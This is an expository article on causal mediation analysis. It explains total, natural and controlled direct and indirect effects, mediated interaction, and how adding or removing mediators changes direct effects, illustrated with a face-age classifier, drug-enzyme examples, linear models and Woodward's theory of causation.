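# Total and direct causal effects of a feature on a model's output, and how the choice of causal model changes them

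## Causal models, mediators and the three effects

The total effect of one variable on another is the whole change in the second when someone sets the first to a new value. Some of that change may pass through variables in between, called mediators, and this part is the indirect effect. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through any mediator. Epidemiologists and social scientists have long used this distinction to study, for example, whether a drug helps by itself or through something else it sets off in the body. The distinction also applies to explaining machine-learning models, because a feature of the input can affect a model's output along more than one path.

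Suppose a classifier labels photographs of faces "young" or "old", and we want to measure how much a person's apparent age influences its output. We can redraw a young face as an old one and run the classifier again, but older people more often have gray hair, so we have to decide whether to change the hair too. If we make it gray, the measured influence of age includes the influence of gray hair. If we leave the hair as it was, the measurement includes only the other signs of age, such as wrinkles and bags under the eyes. For a classifier that relies almost entirely on hair colour, the redrawing with gray hair would show a large influence of age, and the one with unchanged hair would show almost none.

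In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier of this kind, a 50-layer image network trained on CelebA. CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as smiling, glasses and young age. Their causal graph, which has arrows from age to gray hair and from age to glasses, is the example used here.

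### Features, predictions and labels

The word "feature" has at least three uses in this literature. It can mean an input column, a number given to the model, such as the brightness of one pixel or a loan applicant's income. It can mean a concept, a property that people see in the input and have a word for, such as gray hair, even though no single pixel contains it. Or it can mean an internal activation, a number (or a direction in a space of numbers) that the model computes between input and output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) studies the third kind. It examines a structure in a language model's activations and defines the structure's effect on a concept as the change in the probability of words that express the concept when one moves the activation along the structure.

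Concepts, pixels and activations sit at different points of one causal chain. Concepts, such as age in the face example, describe the state of the world. That state produces the pixels, the pixels produce the activations, and the activations produce the output. Dyeing the hair in a photograph changes thousands of pixels and many activations, while overwriting one activation changes no pixels. So "the effect of gray hair" on the output means one thing for the hair in the picture and another for a direction in the network that correlates with it.

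The model's prediction is also distinct from the attribute it predicts. As Bjøru and colleagues point out, the pixels always cause the prediction, but they do not cause the person's age. Instead, the person's age affects the picture. When the question is how age influences the classifier, the outcome is therefore the prediction, whether or not it is correct, so the question can be answered for a bad classifier as well as a good one.

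### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables, one equation for each that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the face example two equations are enough:

$$M = f_M(X, G, U_M), \qquad Y = f_Y(X, M, U_Y).$$

Here $X$ is apparent age (1 for old and 0 for young, the reverse of the CelebA label), $G$ is gender, $M$ is gray hair and $Y$ is the prediction, with 1 for "old". The function $f_Y$ combines two steps, making a picture from the attributes and running the classifier on it, so the photograph is not a separate variable. The noise term $U_Y$ holds whatever else the picture contains, such as pose, lighting and background. The arrow from $X$ to $Y$ covers every sign of age except gray hair. For brevity, glasses are counted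 among these signs.

It helps to see what an equation with a noise term looks like when someone has written it out. Gray hair has two binary causes, hence four combinations of causes, hence $2^4 = 16$ possible rules that map the combinations to gray or not gray. The noise term picks a rule for each person. Bjøru and colleagues excluded implausible rules, such as one under which a person is gray when young and not when old, and let the data set the probabilities of the five that remained:

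- never gray: 0.774
- gray if old and male: 0.151
- gray if old: 0.071
- gray if old or male: 0.003
- always gray: 0.001

These numbers imply that more than three quarters of the population would never go gray. According to the paper, this reflects the celebrities in the dataset, and anyone who wanted explanations that fit ordinary expectations about hair would have to rebalance the distribution.

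An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation, so that its causes no longer affect it. This differs from observing cases in which the variable already has that value. Suppose we now want to know how gray hair influences the classifier. In the photographs, people with gray hair are mostly old and also have wrinkles, so comparing gray-haired with dark-haired faces mixes the influence of the hair with that of the wrinkles. Age is a confounder, a common cause of the feature under study and the output. The intervention $do(M = 1)$ removes the arrow from age to hair and gives a face gray hair without changing its age.

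The same variable can thus be a mediator for one question and something else for another. Gray hair is a mediator when we study the effect of age, but when we study the effect of gray hair itself, age is a confounder. A variable's role cannot be determined from the data and has to be decided on other grounds. Age and gender are correlated in CelebA, but Bjøru and colleagues attributed the correlation to how the photographs were collected and drew no arrow between the two. Gender and smiling are also correlated, and there they kept an arrow, arguing that gender could affect smiling through a person's experience of social expectations, a mediator that their graph omits. Either decision could be disputed.

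Given the equations and noise terms, we can ask about a single case. $Y_x(u)$ is the value that $Y$ would have in situation $u$ after $do(X = x)$, with all noise terms kept as they are in $u$. This is a unit-level counterfactual, where the unit is one person or one picture. Suppose we have a photograph of a young man without gray hair and want to know whether he would be gray if he were old. We can rule out the last two rules of the list, since under either of them he would already be gray. The remaining three have a combined probability of 0.996, and two of them, with a combined probability of 0.222, make him gray under $do(X = 1)$. The probability that he would be gray is therefore $0.222/0.996$, or about 0.223. For a young woman without gray hair, the same procedure gives about 0.074. A man drawn at random and made old would be gray with probability 0.226, which is close to 0.223 but is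 a different quantity, because it ignores what the photograph shows about this particular man.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The definitions that follow are those of Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper he first presented at a conference in 2001. Let the feature change from $x$ to $x'$, and let $E$ stand for the average over units. The total effect is

$$TE(x \to x') = E(Y_{x'}) - E(Y_x).$$

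Everything downstream of the feature responds. In the face example, the man grows old, his hair turns gray if his rule for hair makes it so, and the classifier runs on the result. In a later paper with the same main title, *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020) describe the total effect as how much we would expect $Y$ to change if we changed $X$ from one value to the other. They also stress that the total effect doesn't depend on how often those values occur. For example, winning the lottery has a large effect on what people spend, although hardly anybody wins.

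For a direct effect one has to hold the mediator still, and there is a choice about where. The controlled direct effect fixes it at some value $m$ for everybody:

$$CDE(x \to x'; m) = E(Y_{x',m}) - E(Y_{x,m}).$$

With $m = 0$ this compares old and young faces that all have dark hair, with $m = 1$ old and young faces that all have gray hair. The natural direct effect instead leaves each unit with the mediator value that it had before the change:

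$$NDE(x \to x') = E(Y_{x',M_x}) - E(Y_x).$$

Here $M_x$ is the value that the mediator takes under $do(X = x)$. If $x$ is "young", each person becomes old but keeps the hair color they had when young, which is usually dark and rarely gray. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it may alter how well the drug works. To find the controlled direct effect of the drug, one prescribes the same aspirin dose to all patients. To find the natural direct effect, one has each patient take as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

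The natural indirect effect turns this around. The feature keeps its old value and the mediator moves to where the change would have taken it:

$$NIE(x \to x') = E(Y_{x,M_{x'}}) - E(Y_x).$$

That is a young face with the hair it would have in old age. Pearl gives no controlled version of this indirect effect because none is possible. Holding hair fixed blocks the path through hair, but the direct path has no variable between its two ends that could be held fixed to block it.

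Both natural effects involve a combination that never occurs by itself: the feature at one value, the mediator at the value that belongs to the other. No experiment on two groups of patients shows it, since a patient who receives the drug can no longer reveal how much aspirin they would have taken without it. Pearl proved that the averages are nevertheless computable under certain conditions. The simplest case is a model with independent noise terms in which nothing confounds the effect of $X$ on $M$. There the natural direct effect is a weighted average of controlled ones,

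$$NDE(x \to x') = \sum_m \big(E(Y \mid x', m) - E(Y \mid x, m)\big)\, P(m \mid x),$$

and the indirect effect applies the shift in the mediator to the outcome at the old feature value:

$$NIE(x \to x') = \sum_m E(Y \mid x, m)\,\big(P(m \mid x') - P(m \mid x)\big).$$

Anyone can run a classifier twice on variants of the same picture, which isn't possible with a patient. But the causal model still relies on an assumption about what hair the person would have in old age, and rerunning the classifier cannot test that assumption.

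### How the parts add up

One would expect the total effect to equal the direct effect plus the indirect effect. In general it does not. What Pearl proved is

$$TE(x \to x') = NDE(x \to x') - NIE(x' \to x).$$

The total effect of a change is the natural direct effect of that change minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. By definition, $NDE(x \to x') = E(Y_{x',M_x}) - E(Y_x)$ and $NIE(x' \to x) = E(Y_{x',M_x}) - E(Y_{x'})$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the mixed term $E(Y_{x',M_x})$ and leaves $E(Y_{x'}) - E(Y_x)$, which is the total effect. The same cancellation proves the identity with the direct and indirect effects exchanged, $TE(x \to x') = NIE(x \to x') - NDE(x' \to x)$.

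We can go from the old state to the new one in two steps, first changing the feature while holding the mediator fixed, then letting the mediator respond. The size of the second step is the indirect effect measured at the feature's new value, which may differ from the indirect effect measured at its old value.

In a linear model it does. Let

$$M = aX + U_M, \qquad Y = cX + bM + U_Y.$$

Substituting the equation for $M$ into the one for $Y$ gives $Y = (c + ab)X + bU_M + U_Y$. A change from $x$ to $x'$ then has the total effect $(c + ab)(x' - x)$, the natural direct effect $c(x' - x)$ and the natural indirect effect $ab(x' - x)$. Reversing the change only flips the sign of each effect, so the minus sign in the theorem becomes a plus, and the total effect is the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects. With more mediators, one still finds the total effect of a unit change by multiplying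 the coefficients along each path from the feature to the output and adding the products. The controlled direct effect is also $c(x' - x)$, whatever the mediator's fixed value, which is why "the direct effect" was unambiguous in the older statistical literature on linear models.

Classifiers are not linear, and two small examples show the problems this causes. In both, all variables are binary, the mediator copies the feature ($M = X$), and $X$ changes from 0 to 1.

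Let $Y = X \text{ AND } M$, so that the output is 1 only if both are 1. An example is a classifier that outputs "old" only for faces with both lined skin ($X$) and gray hair ($M$), in a world where people's hair turns gray exactly when their skin becomes lined. Changing $X$ from 0 to 1 also changes $M$ from 0 to 1, so $Y$ goes from 0 to 1 and the total effect is 1. For the natural direct effect, $X$ becomes 1 while $M$ keeps its earlier value of 0, so the output stays at 0. For the natural indirect effect, $X$ stays at 0 while $M$ becomes 1, and the output again stays at 0. The natural direct and indirect effects are therefore both 0, even though the total effect is 1. Pearl's paper describes such a patient, who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a similar case, in which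 a drug activates a protein and can attack the disease only with that protein's help.

Now let $Y = X \text{ OR } M$, so lined skin or gray hair is enough for "old". The total effect is again 1. With $X$ at 1 and $M$ held at 0, the output is 1, so the natural direct effect is 1. With $X$ at 0 and $M$ moved to 1, the output is also 1, so the natural indirect effect is 1, and the two effects now sum to 2.

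Pearl's theorem holds in both cases. For AND, the reverse change starts from an output of 1. Moving only the mediator back to 0 lowers the output to 0, so the reverse indirect effect is $-1$ and the total is $0 - (-1) = 1$. For OR, moving only the mediator back leaves the output at 1, so the reverse indirect effect is 0 and the total is $1 - 0 = 1$.

The cause of the trouble is interaction: the effect of the feature depends on the value of the mediator. For binary variables one can put a number on it. Write $Y_{xm}$ for the output at feature value $x$ and mediator value $m$, and $M_0$ and $M_1$ for the mediator before and after the change. Then the total effect exceeds the sum of the two natural effects by

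$$(Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00})(M_1 - M_0).$$

This term is the mediated interaction, one of four components into which the epidemiologist VanderWeele split the total effect. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* tabulates all four for the binary case, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general formulas. The first bracket is zero when the feature changes the output by the same amount at both values of the mediator. It is 1 for AND, where the output requires both inputs, and $-1$ for OR, where either input is enough. The second bracket is 1 in both examples. So the total effect for AND is entirely mediated interaction, while for OR the interaction subtracts what the direct and indirect effects count twice.

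Where does that leave someone who wants two parts that sum to the total? They can have them, provided that they assign the interaction to one side. The natural direct effect holds the mediator at its value before the change. One may equally well hold it at its value after the change, which gives

$$TDE(x \to x') = E(Y_{x',M_{x'}}) - E(Y_{x,M_{x'}}),$$

known, a little confusingly, as the total direct effect. For AND this is $1 - 0 = 1$: with gray hair already in place, the lined skin makes all the difference. For OR it is $1 - 1 = 0$, because gray hair has already tipped the output. Added to the natural indirect effects of 0 and 1 it gives the right total both times. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) states the general pattern: a direct effect with the mediator at one of its two levels pairs with an indirect effect that has the feature at the opposite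 level. Neither pairing has a better claim than the other. An analyst who reports that age acts on the AND classifier "entirely directly" and one who reports "entirely indirectly" may have run the same model and differ only in which term got the interaction.

Researchers do not always state this choice. In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models respond to the core meaning of a question or to its wording. Changing the meaning of "What is 50 times 20?" requires changing some of its words, so they treated the wording as a mediator. Their "direct causal effect" is the total effect minus the effect of giving the question its new wording while keeping its old meaning. This is a total direct effect as defined above. No question has both the new wording and the old meaning, so they substituted questions that keep the meaning and change the wording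 in as similar a way as possible.

### A worked case with probabilities

*Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (Peña, 2023) uses an example from Pearl that is less extreme than the AND and OR examples. A drug ($X$) raises the chance that an enzyme ($M$) is present in the blood from 0.40 to 0.75, and recovery ($Y$) depends on both the drug and the enzyme. With the drug, the chance of recovery is 0.8 if the enzyme is present and 0.4 if it is absent. Without the drug, it is 0.3 if the enzyme is present and 0.2 if it is absent.

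Treated patients recover with probability $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.70$ and untreated ones with probability $0.40 \times 0.3 + 0.60 \times 0.2 = 0.24$, so the total effect is 0.46. The drug raises the probability of recovery by 0.5 when the enzyme is present and by 0.2 when it is absent. Weighting these increases by the untreated enzyme rate gives the natural direct effect, $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. The natural indirect effect is how much untreated patients' probability of recovery would rise if they had the enzyme as often as treated patients do, $0.35 \times 0.1 = 0.035$. These two effects sum to 0.355, and the remaining 0.105 of the total effect is the mediated interaction, $0.3 \times 0.35$.

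| | AND | OR | Drug and enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Controlled direct effect, mediator at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Controlled direct effect, mediator at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Natural direct effect | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Natural indirect effect | 0 | 1 | 0.035 |
| Mediated interaction | 1 | −1 | 0.105 |
| Total direct effect | 1 | 0 | 0.425 |

The table gives four different measures of the direct effect: the two controlled direct effects, the natural direct effect and the total direct effect. For the drug, they range from 0.20 to 0.50. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that when the cause and the mediator interact, subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect leaves a remainder with no meaningful causal interpretation, so it can't be read as the indirect effect. For the AND classifier, the remainder would be 1 or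 0 depending on the value at which the hair is fixed.

Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect when there is no interaction at the level of single units. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* constructs a population with no such interaction and no confounding. The total effect there is 0.5646 and the direct effect is 0.3793. The difference, 0.1853, equals the effect of the feature on the mediator multiplied by the effect of the mediator on the outcome. Absence of confounding alone would not have been enough to guarantee this. An analyst who explains a model by setting its inputs has removed confounding, and may wrongly assume that this makes the subtraction valid.

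Peña's more basic objection to the natural effects is that they depend on the starting value. The natural direct effect is 0.32 when going from untreated to treated, but $-0.425$ when going back. He proposes weighting the drug's effect by the enzyme rate in the current population, treated and untreated together, so that no starting value is needed. With a share $p$ of patients on the drug, the result is $0.32 + 0.105p$. It rises from the natural direct effect when nobody takes the drug to the total direct effect when everybody does. The measure therefore depends on how common treatment is, unlike the effects defined above.

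Whether that is a good trade depends on the question. Pearl used 0.32 to predict how a cheaper drug without the effect on the enzyme would perform, and Peña argues that his own measure is the right one for this. If the new drug replaces the old one, though, no one gets the enzyme boost any more, so $p$ is zero for this purpose and the result is 0.32 again. Peña grants that the natural effects are informative where the context makes the reference value clear. This is the case when explaining a single photograph, because the picture supplies the starting value. A summary over a whole dataset of young and old faces has no single starting value, so it should report the direction of the change along with the number.

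The number of variants of each effect grows with the number of mediators. According to *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, the effect along each path has eight variants when there are two mediators, because three other places in the formula can each hold either the old or the new value of the feature. Some earlier researchers picked one variant for each path, added them up and reported each as a share of the sum, but this sum does not generally equal the total effect. Single-path effects also have uses, which this report covers later.

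### Models at two levels of detail

The face model has four variables, while the photograph has thousands of pixels and the network behind the classifier has millions of internal quantities. Causal abstraction connects the small model with the large one. Roughly, as *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) puts it, a coarse model is an abstraction of a detailed one when interventions on the coarse model can be translated into interventions on the detailed one that have the same effect. If turning the hair gray in the four-variable model changes the prediction, then recolouring the corresponding pixels and running the real classifier should change it too. In the version given in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), each variable of the coarse model corresponds to a cluster of variables in the detailed one, and some detailed variables correspond to nothing and are dropped. For neural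 networks one can check such a match by experiment because the detailed model is fully known, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) contrasts with the usual situation in science. Several definitions of abstraction exist that differ in strictness, and *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) left open which of them suits which application. The simplest way to make a model coarser is to leave out a mediator. If gray hair is left out of the face model, its influence moves into the arrow from age to the prediction, where it counts as direct.

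## What adding or removing a mediator does to each effect

Leaving gray hair out of the face model takes one substitution. Without gender, which plays no part here, the full model has the equations

$$M = f_M(X, U_M), \qquad Y = f_Y(X, M, U_Y),$$

with $X$ for age, $M$ for gray hair and $Y$ for the prediction. Wherever $M$ appears in the second equation, we write the right-hand side of the first:

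$$Y = f_Y\big(X, f_M(X, U_M), U_Y\big).$$

The right-hand side now depends only on age and the two noise terms, so we can shorten it to $g(X, U)$, with $U = (U_M, U_Y)$. This operation, called marginalization, leaves a graph with a single arrow, from age to the prediction. The random part of hair colour is now part of the noise in the prediction.

### Why the total effect stays the same

Set age to $x$ in both models and follow one person, with noise values $u = (u_M, u_Y)$. In the full model, the intervention replaces only the equation for age. The hair equation still holds and gives $M_x(u) = f_M(x, u_M)$. The prediction equation takes this value and gives

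$$Y_x(u) = f_Y\big(x, f_M(x, u_M), u_Y\big).$$

In the reduced model the prediction is $g(x, u)$, which we defined as this same expression, so the two models give the same prediction for every age $x$ and noise value $u$. Marginalization also doesn't change the distribution of the noise, so the average prediction over people is the same in both models, and so is the total effect.

Agreement for every $u$ is more than we need for the averages, but it is useful when an average hides individual effects. *Enhancing Causal Effect Estimation with Diffusion-Generated Data* (Chen, Shen and Pan, 2025) gives the example $Y = XU$, where $U$ is normal noise with mean zero. Changing $X$ from 0 to 1 raises $Y$ by 0.5 when $U = 0.5$ and lowers it by 0.5 when $U = -0.5$. The average effect is zero, although $Y$ changes in nearly every case. If a mediator carried this influence, removing it from the model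 would preserve the individual effects as well as their average.

Unlike the total effect, the direct effect can change when a mediator is removed. The reduced model has no mediator to hold fixed when age changes, so the direct effect equals the total effect. For the drug and the enzyme in the previous section, the total effect was 0.46, the natural direct effect was 0.32, and the controlled direct effect with the enzyme present was 0.50. If the enzyme is left out of the model, the direct effect becomes 0.46, which is higher than the natural direct effect but lower than that controlled direct effect.

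Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) treat the general case in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*. If the graph has no cycles, one can always remove any set of variables by substitution, one after another or all at once. The remaining model gives the same results for every intervention on the variables it still contains, and the same counterfactuals. With feedback, substitution can fail because the equations for the removed variables may have more than one solution. In one of their examples, a mediator obeys $M = M - M^2 + X^2$, which holds for both $M = X$ and $M = -X$. If $Y$ copies $M$, then $do(X = 2)$ allows both $Y = 2$ and $Y = -2$, so $Y$ can't be written as a function of $X$. A classifier that computes its output from the input in a single pass has no such loops.

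Adding a mediator is the same operation in reverse, and the total effect again does not change, provided that substituting the new equation gives back the old one. This condition can fail in practice. Someone who studies hair more closely may find that the original arrow from age to the prediction was wrong. The total effect then also changes, but because of the correction rather than the added mediator.

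### A linear example with three signs of age

Suppose a classifier computes an "oldness" score from gray hair, glasses and wrinkles, all measured on continuous scales. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy:

$$\text{hair} = 0.5X + U_1, \qquad \text{glasses} = 0.5X + U_2, \qquad \text{wrinkles} = 0.8X + U_3,$$

$$\text{score} = \text{hair} + 0.6\,\text{glasses} + 2\,\text{wrinkles} + U_4.$$

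One unit of age adds $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ to the score through hair, $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ through glasses and $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ through wrinkles, for a total effect of 2.4. We get the direct effect for a given choice of mediators by substituting out the other variables and reading off the coefficient of age.

| Mediators named | Score, without noise | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
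| None | 2.4 age | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Hair | 1.9 age + hair | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Hair, glasses | 1.6 age + hair + 0.6 glasses | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Hair, glasses, wrinkles | hair + 0.6 glasses + 2 wrinkles | 0 | 2.4 |

The classifier is the same in all four rows. In a linear model, the direct effect is the sum over all paths from the feature to the output that avoid every named mediator, so it changes when a new mediator lies on a path that was previously counted. Naming a mediator can also increase the direct effect. If the classifier treated glasses as a sign of youth, with weight $-0.6$, the total effect would be 1.8. Naming hair would reduce the direct effect to 1.3, and naming glasses as well would raise it to 1.6.

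The total effect, in the first row of this table, is a direct effect with no mediators held fixed. The effect of age with hair held fixed is as stable as the total effect. It is 1.9 in every model that contains hair, whatever else the model contains, because the theorem of Bongers and colleagues also covers joint interventions on age and hair. "The direct effect of age" can change with the model when the analyst doesn't name the mediators held fixed, because the reader then has to take them from the analyst's graph.

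Listing the mediators held fixed is easy when they are hair and glasses. Holding fixed everything that lies between age and the score is harder because, as Chen and colleagues warn, mediators can be unknown, hard to measure or too numerous to account for.

The same thing happens in nonlinear networks. *Causal Abstraction* contains a very small one that computes the larger of two positive numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its three hidden units are

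$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \qquad h_3 = x_1 + x_2,$$

and its output is half their sum. For inputs 3 and 1, the hidden units are 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3. Raise $x_1$ from 3 to 5 and the output rises to 5, a total effect of 2. With all three units named, $x_1$ has no direct effect, because everything it does goes through them. The paper then removes $h_3$, which turns the output into $\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 + x_1 + x_2)$. If we now hold $h_1$ at 2 and $h_2$ at 0 and raise $x_1$ to 5, the output becomes 4, so the direct effect is 1. If we remove the other two units as well, it is 2.

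### A copy of the feature

Can we make a direct effect vanish without learning anything new about the system? Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, describe a construction that does this. Start from a feature that acts on the output with no mediator at all, $Y = f_Y(X, U_Y)$. Insert a variable $\tilde{X}$ that is an exact copy of $X$, and let the output read the copy:

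$$\tilde{X} = X, \qquad Y = f_Y(\tilde{X}, U_Y).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives back the original model, so the total effect does not change. If we hold the copy at any value $\tilde{x}$ and change $X$ from $x$ to $x'$, the output stays at $f_Y(\tilde{x}, U_Y)$. The controlled direct effect is therefore zero at every value of the copy, and so is the natural direct effect, which holds the copy at the old value $x$. If $X$ also acts through other mediators, we can put the copy on the direct arrow alone, with the same result.

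Janzing and colleagues argue that, from a physicist's point of view, it should always be possible to refine a graph by adding such a copy, because any influence travels as a signal that one can inspect just after it leaves its source. In software, the copy often already exists. A loan program may store an applicant's income in a table and pass a second copy of the number to the model. An engineer can overwrite the second copy without changing the first, so the two are separate variables. In a graph that contains both, the income in the table has no direct effect on the decision in any such program, whether the program relies on income or hardly uses it.

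The same happens with concepts in a photograph, such as age, hair, glasses and gender. They can affect the prediction only through the pixels, so if we make the photograph its own variable instead of leaving it inside $f_Y$, the direct effect of each concept is zero.

Janzing and colleagues used the copy to test a different measure, intrinsic causal contribution (see the section on correlated input features). Inserting a copy leaves that measure unchanged, but removing a mediator that has its own noise can change it. The invariance proved above for the total effect therefore does not extend to every measure that holds no mediator fixed.

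### What removing a variable costs

The total effect of the feature survives marginalization, but the reduced model can be harder to use for other purposes.

One cost arises when the removed mediator had two effects that the model keeps. Suppose that age causes a loss of pigment, and that this loss turns both hair and beard gray:

$$P = 0.5X + U_P, \qquad \text{hair} = P + U_H, \qquad \text{beard} = P + U_B.$$

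After we remove $P$, the equations are

$$\text{hair} = 0.5X + (U_P + U_H), \qquad \text{beard} = 0.5X + (U_P + U_B).$$

Both noise terms now contain $U_P$. The total effect of age is still 0.5 on each, but a man whose hair is grayer than his age would predict tends to have a grayer beard too, and no variable in the reduced model explains this. Dyeing a man's hair doesn't change his beard, so the direct effect of age on the beard is 0.5 when hair is held fixed by intervention. Pearl's formula for computing natural direct effects from data assumes independent noise, so an analyst who ignores the shared noise will get the direct effect wrong. If all the noise terms are normal with variance 1, comparing men with equally gray hair gives 0.25 per unit of age, half the true value.

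Removing a confounder has a different drawback. Suppose that in the linear example the feature is gray hair, the common cause is age, and the score equals $\text{hair} + 1.9X$ plus noise. The total effect of hair on the score is 1. The substitution argument also works for confounders, so the effect of setting hair to a new value is still 1 after we remove age. We can measure this effect by redrawing the hair in a photograph and running the classifier again.

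Someone who only has records of hair and score will not find the effect of 1. If age has variance 1 and the noise in hair has variance 0.75, then hair also has variance 1, and the slope of the score on hair is $1 + 1.9 \times 0.5 = 1.95$, almost twice the effect. If the data included age, one could compare people of the same age and recover the effect of 1. The effect is still well defined when age is missing, but the data may no longer determine it.

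An extra assumption sometimes helps when a confounder is hidden. Chen and colleagues reconstruct the confounder's influence from the variables it affects, assuming that the reconstruction captures everything the confounder contributes to the outcome. This assumption can be tested only partly with data.

### Direct causes in philosophy

Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to define "direct cause". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the common-sense idea behind one family of theories, which is that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should change E. James Woodward made this idea precise in *Making Things Happen* (2003), and three of his notions are relevant here.

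- $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on $X$ changes $Y$ or its probability distribution while further interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed.
- $X$ is a total cause of $Y$ if an intervention on $X$ alone changes $Y$.
- $X$ is a contributing cause of $Y$, relative to a set of variables, if a chain of direct causes leads from $X$ to $Y$, and some intervention on $X$ changes $Y$ when we hold the variables off this chain at some values.

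The first notion corresponds to a controlled direct effect that is nonzero somewhere, and the second to a total effect. The correspondence is approximate because Woodward counts any change in the outcome's distribution, not just a change in its average. In the example $Y = XU$, changing $X$ from 0 to 1 spreads out the values of $Y$, so $X$ is both a direct and a total cause even though its average effects are zero.

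The definition of a total cause is the only one that does not refer to a set of variables. In the linear example, age is a direct cause of the score relative to the set of age, hair and score, but not when the set also includes glasses and wrinkles. Adding a variable can also turn something into a cause. Let $M = X$ and $Y = X - M$, so the two paths from $X$ to $Y$ cancel. Relative to the set containing just $X$ and $Y$, no intervention on $X$ changes $Y$, so $X$ is not a cause of any kind. If the set also includes $M$ and we hold $M$ fixed, each unit added to $X$ adds one unit to $Y$. Relative to this larger set, $X$ is a direct cause and a contributing cause, though still not a total cause.

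In 2007 the philosopher Michael Strevens objected that definitions like these make causation depend on how we choose to describe the world. Woodward replied in 2008 that direct causation does depend on the choice of variables, and that we need such a notion to decide which arrows to draw in a causal graph. But he argued that $X$ is a contributing cause of $Y$, without qualification, if it meets the definition relative to some set of variables, known or unknown.

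With this reply, whether $X$ matters to $Y$ at all no longer depends on any particular graph. But the reply has a drawback when paths cancel. Someone who has only heard of $X$ and $Y$ may be told, correctly, that $X$ is a cause of $Y$ and still be unable to change $Y$ through $X$, because that takes a second intervention on a variable they don't know about. This is awkward for a theory that ties causation to manipulation. One could instead accept that the dependence on a graph is harmless. A person who wants to act has to decide which variables they can set, and can then ask for direct effects relative to those.

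Woodward's move also can't be repeated for direct causes. If $X$ counted as a direct cause whenever some set of variables made it one, every total cause would be direct, because the set containing only $X$ and $Y$ would do. If $X$ had to be direct relative to every set, the copy construction would leave no direct causes. So we need some other basis for choosing the variables, a problem philosophers call variable choice. *Causal Abstraction* connects this problem with marginalization and with how reliably a cause produces its effect when we ignore the other variables that make a difference. Using the total effect removes part of the problem, since it needs no choice of mediators. An analyst still has to choose the feature, its values and the output, and merging variables or values can also change the total effect, as a later section explains.

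### When different mediators give the same direct effect

Changing the list of mediators does not always change the direct effect, though the copy and the linear example may suggest that it does. In *Equivalence between direct and indirect effects with different sets of intermediate variables*, Kuroki (2016) worked out conditions under which two different lists give the same natural direct and indirect effects.

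Kuroki's motivating case is a production line for integrated circuits. Engineers wanted to know how the thickness of an oxide layer ($X$) affects the threshold voltage of the finished circuit ($Y$) other than through a later heat treatment. They had two measurements that track the heat treatment, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and assumed the chain $X \to S_1 \to S_2 \to Y$ together with a direct arrow $X \to Y$. In standardized units, the total effect of thickness on voltage is $-0.132$, and the direct effect is $-0.063$ whether one holds $S_1$, $S_2$ or both fixed. The three direct effects agree because of the graph, which Kuroki took as given, so the example illustrates the theorem but doesn't test the graph.

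The reason is easy to see in the graph. Thickness reaches $S_2$ only through $S_1$, so fixing either measurement blocks the same path. Kuroki's first theorem states this in terms of independence. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be two sets of mediators. They give the same effects if

$$X \perp (T_2 \setminus T_1) \mid T_1 \quad \text{and} \quad Y \perp (T_1 \setminus T_2) \mid X, T_2,$$

or if the same holds with $T_1$ and $T_2$ exchanged. In words, once we know the first set, the feature tells us nothing more about the variables that only the second set contains. And once we know the feature and the second set, the variables that only the first set contains tell us nothing more about the output. For the circuits, $T_1$ is $S_1$ and $T_2$ is $S_2$, and both conditions hold.

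Adding mediators to an existing list leaves the direct effect unchanged if either of two conditions holds. Either the feature doesn't help predict the new mediators once we know the old ones, or the new mediators don't help predict the output once we know the feature and the old ones. In the linear example, adding glasses to hair meets neither condition, because age predicts glasses even among people with equally gray hair, and the score depends on glasses. The direct effect fell from 1.9 to 1.6. Suppose instead that glasses are already on the list and we add the eye prescription that led the person to buy them. The score depends on the prescription only through the glasses, so the direct effect stays at 1.6. Adding a copy of a mediator already on the list doesn't change the direct effect either, for the same reason, but adding a copy of the feature places a mediator on the direct arrow itself.

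These conditions do not cover every case. Suppose a feature acts through two separate chains with two links each, $S_1 \to S_2$ and $S_3 \to S_4$. The pairs $\{S_1, S_4\}$ and $\{S_2, S_3\}$ each block both chains and give the same direct effect, although they do not meet the conditions of the first theorem. Another theorem of Kuroki covers these pairs using only the variables closest to the output. He also constructed a table of probabilities in which two sets meet none of his conditions but still give the same direct effect by numerical coincidence.

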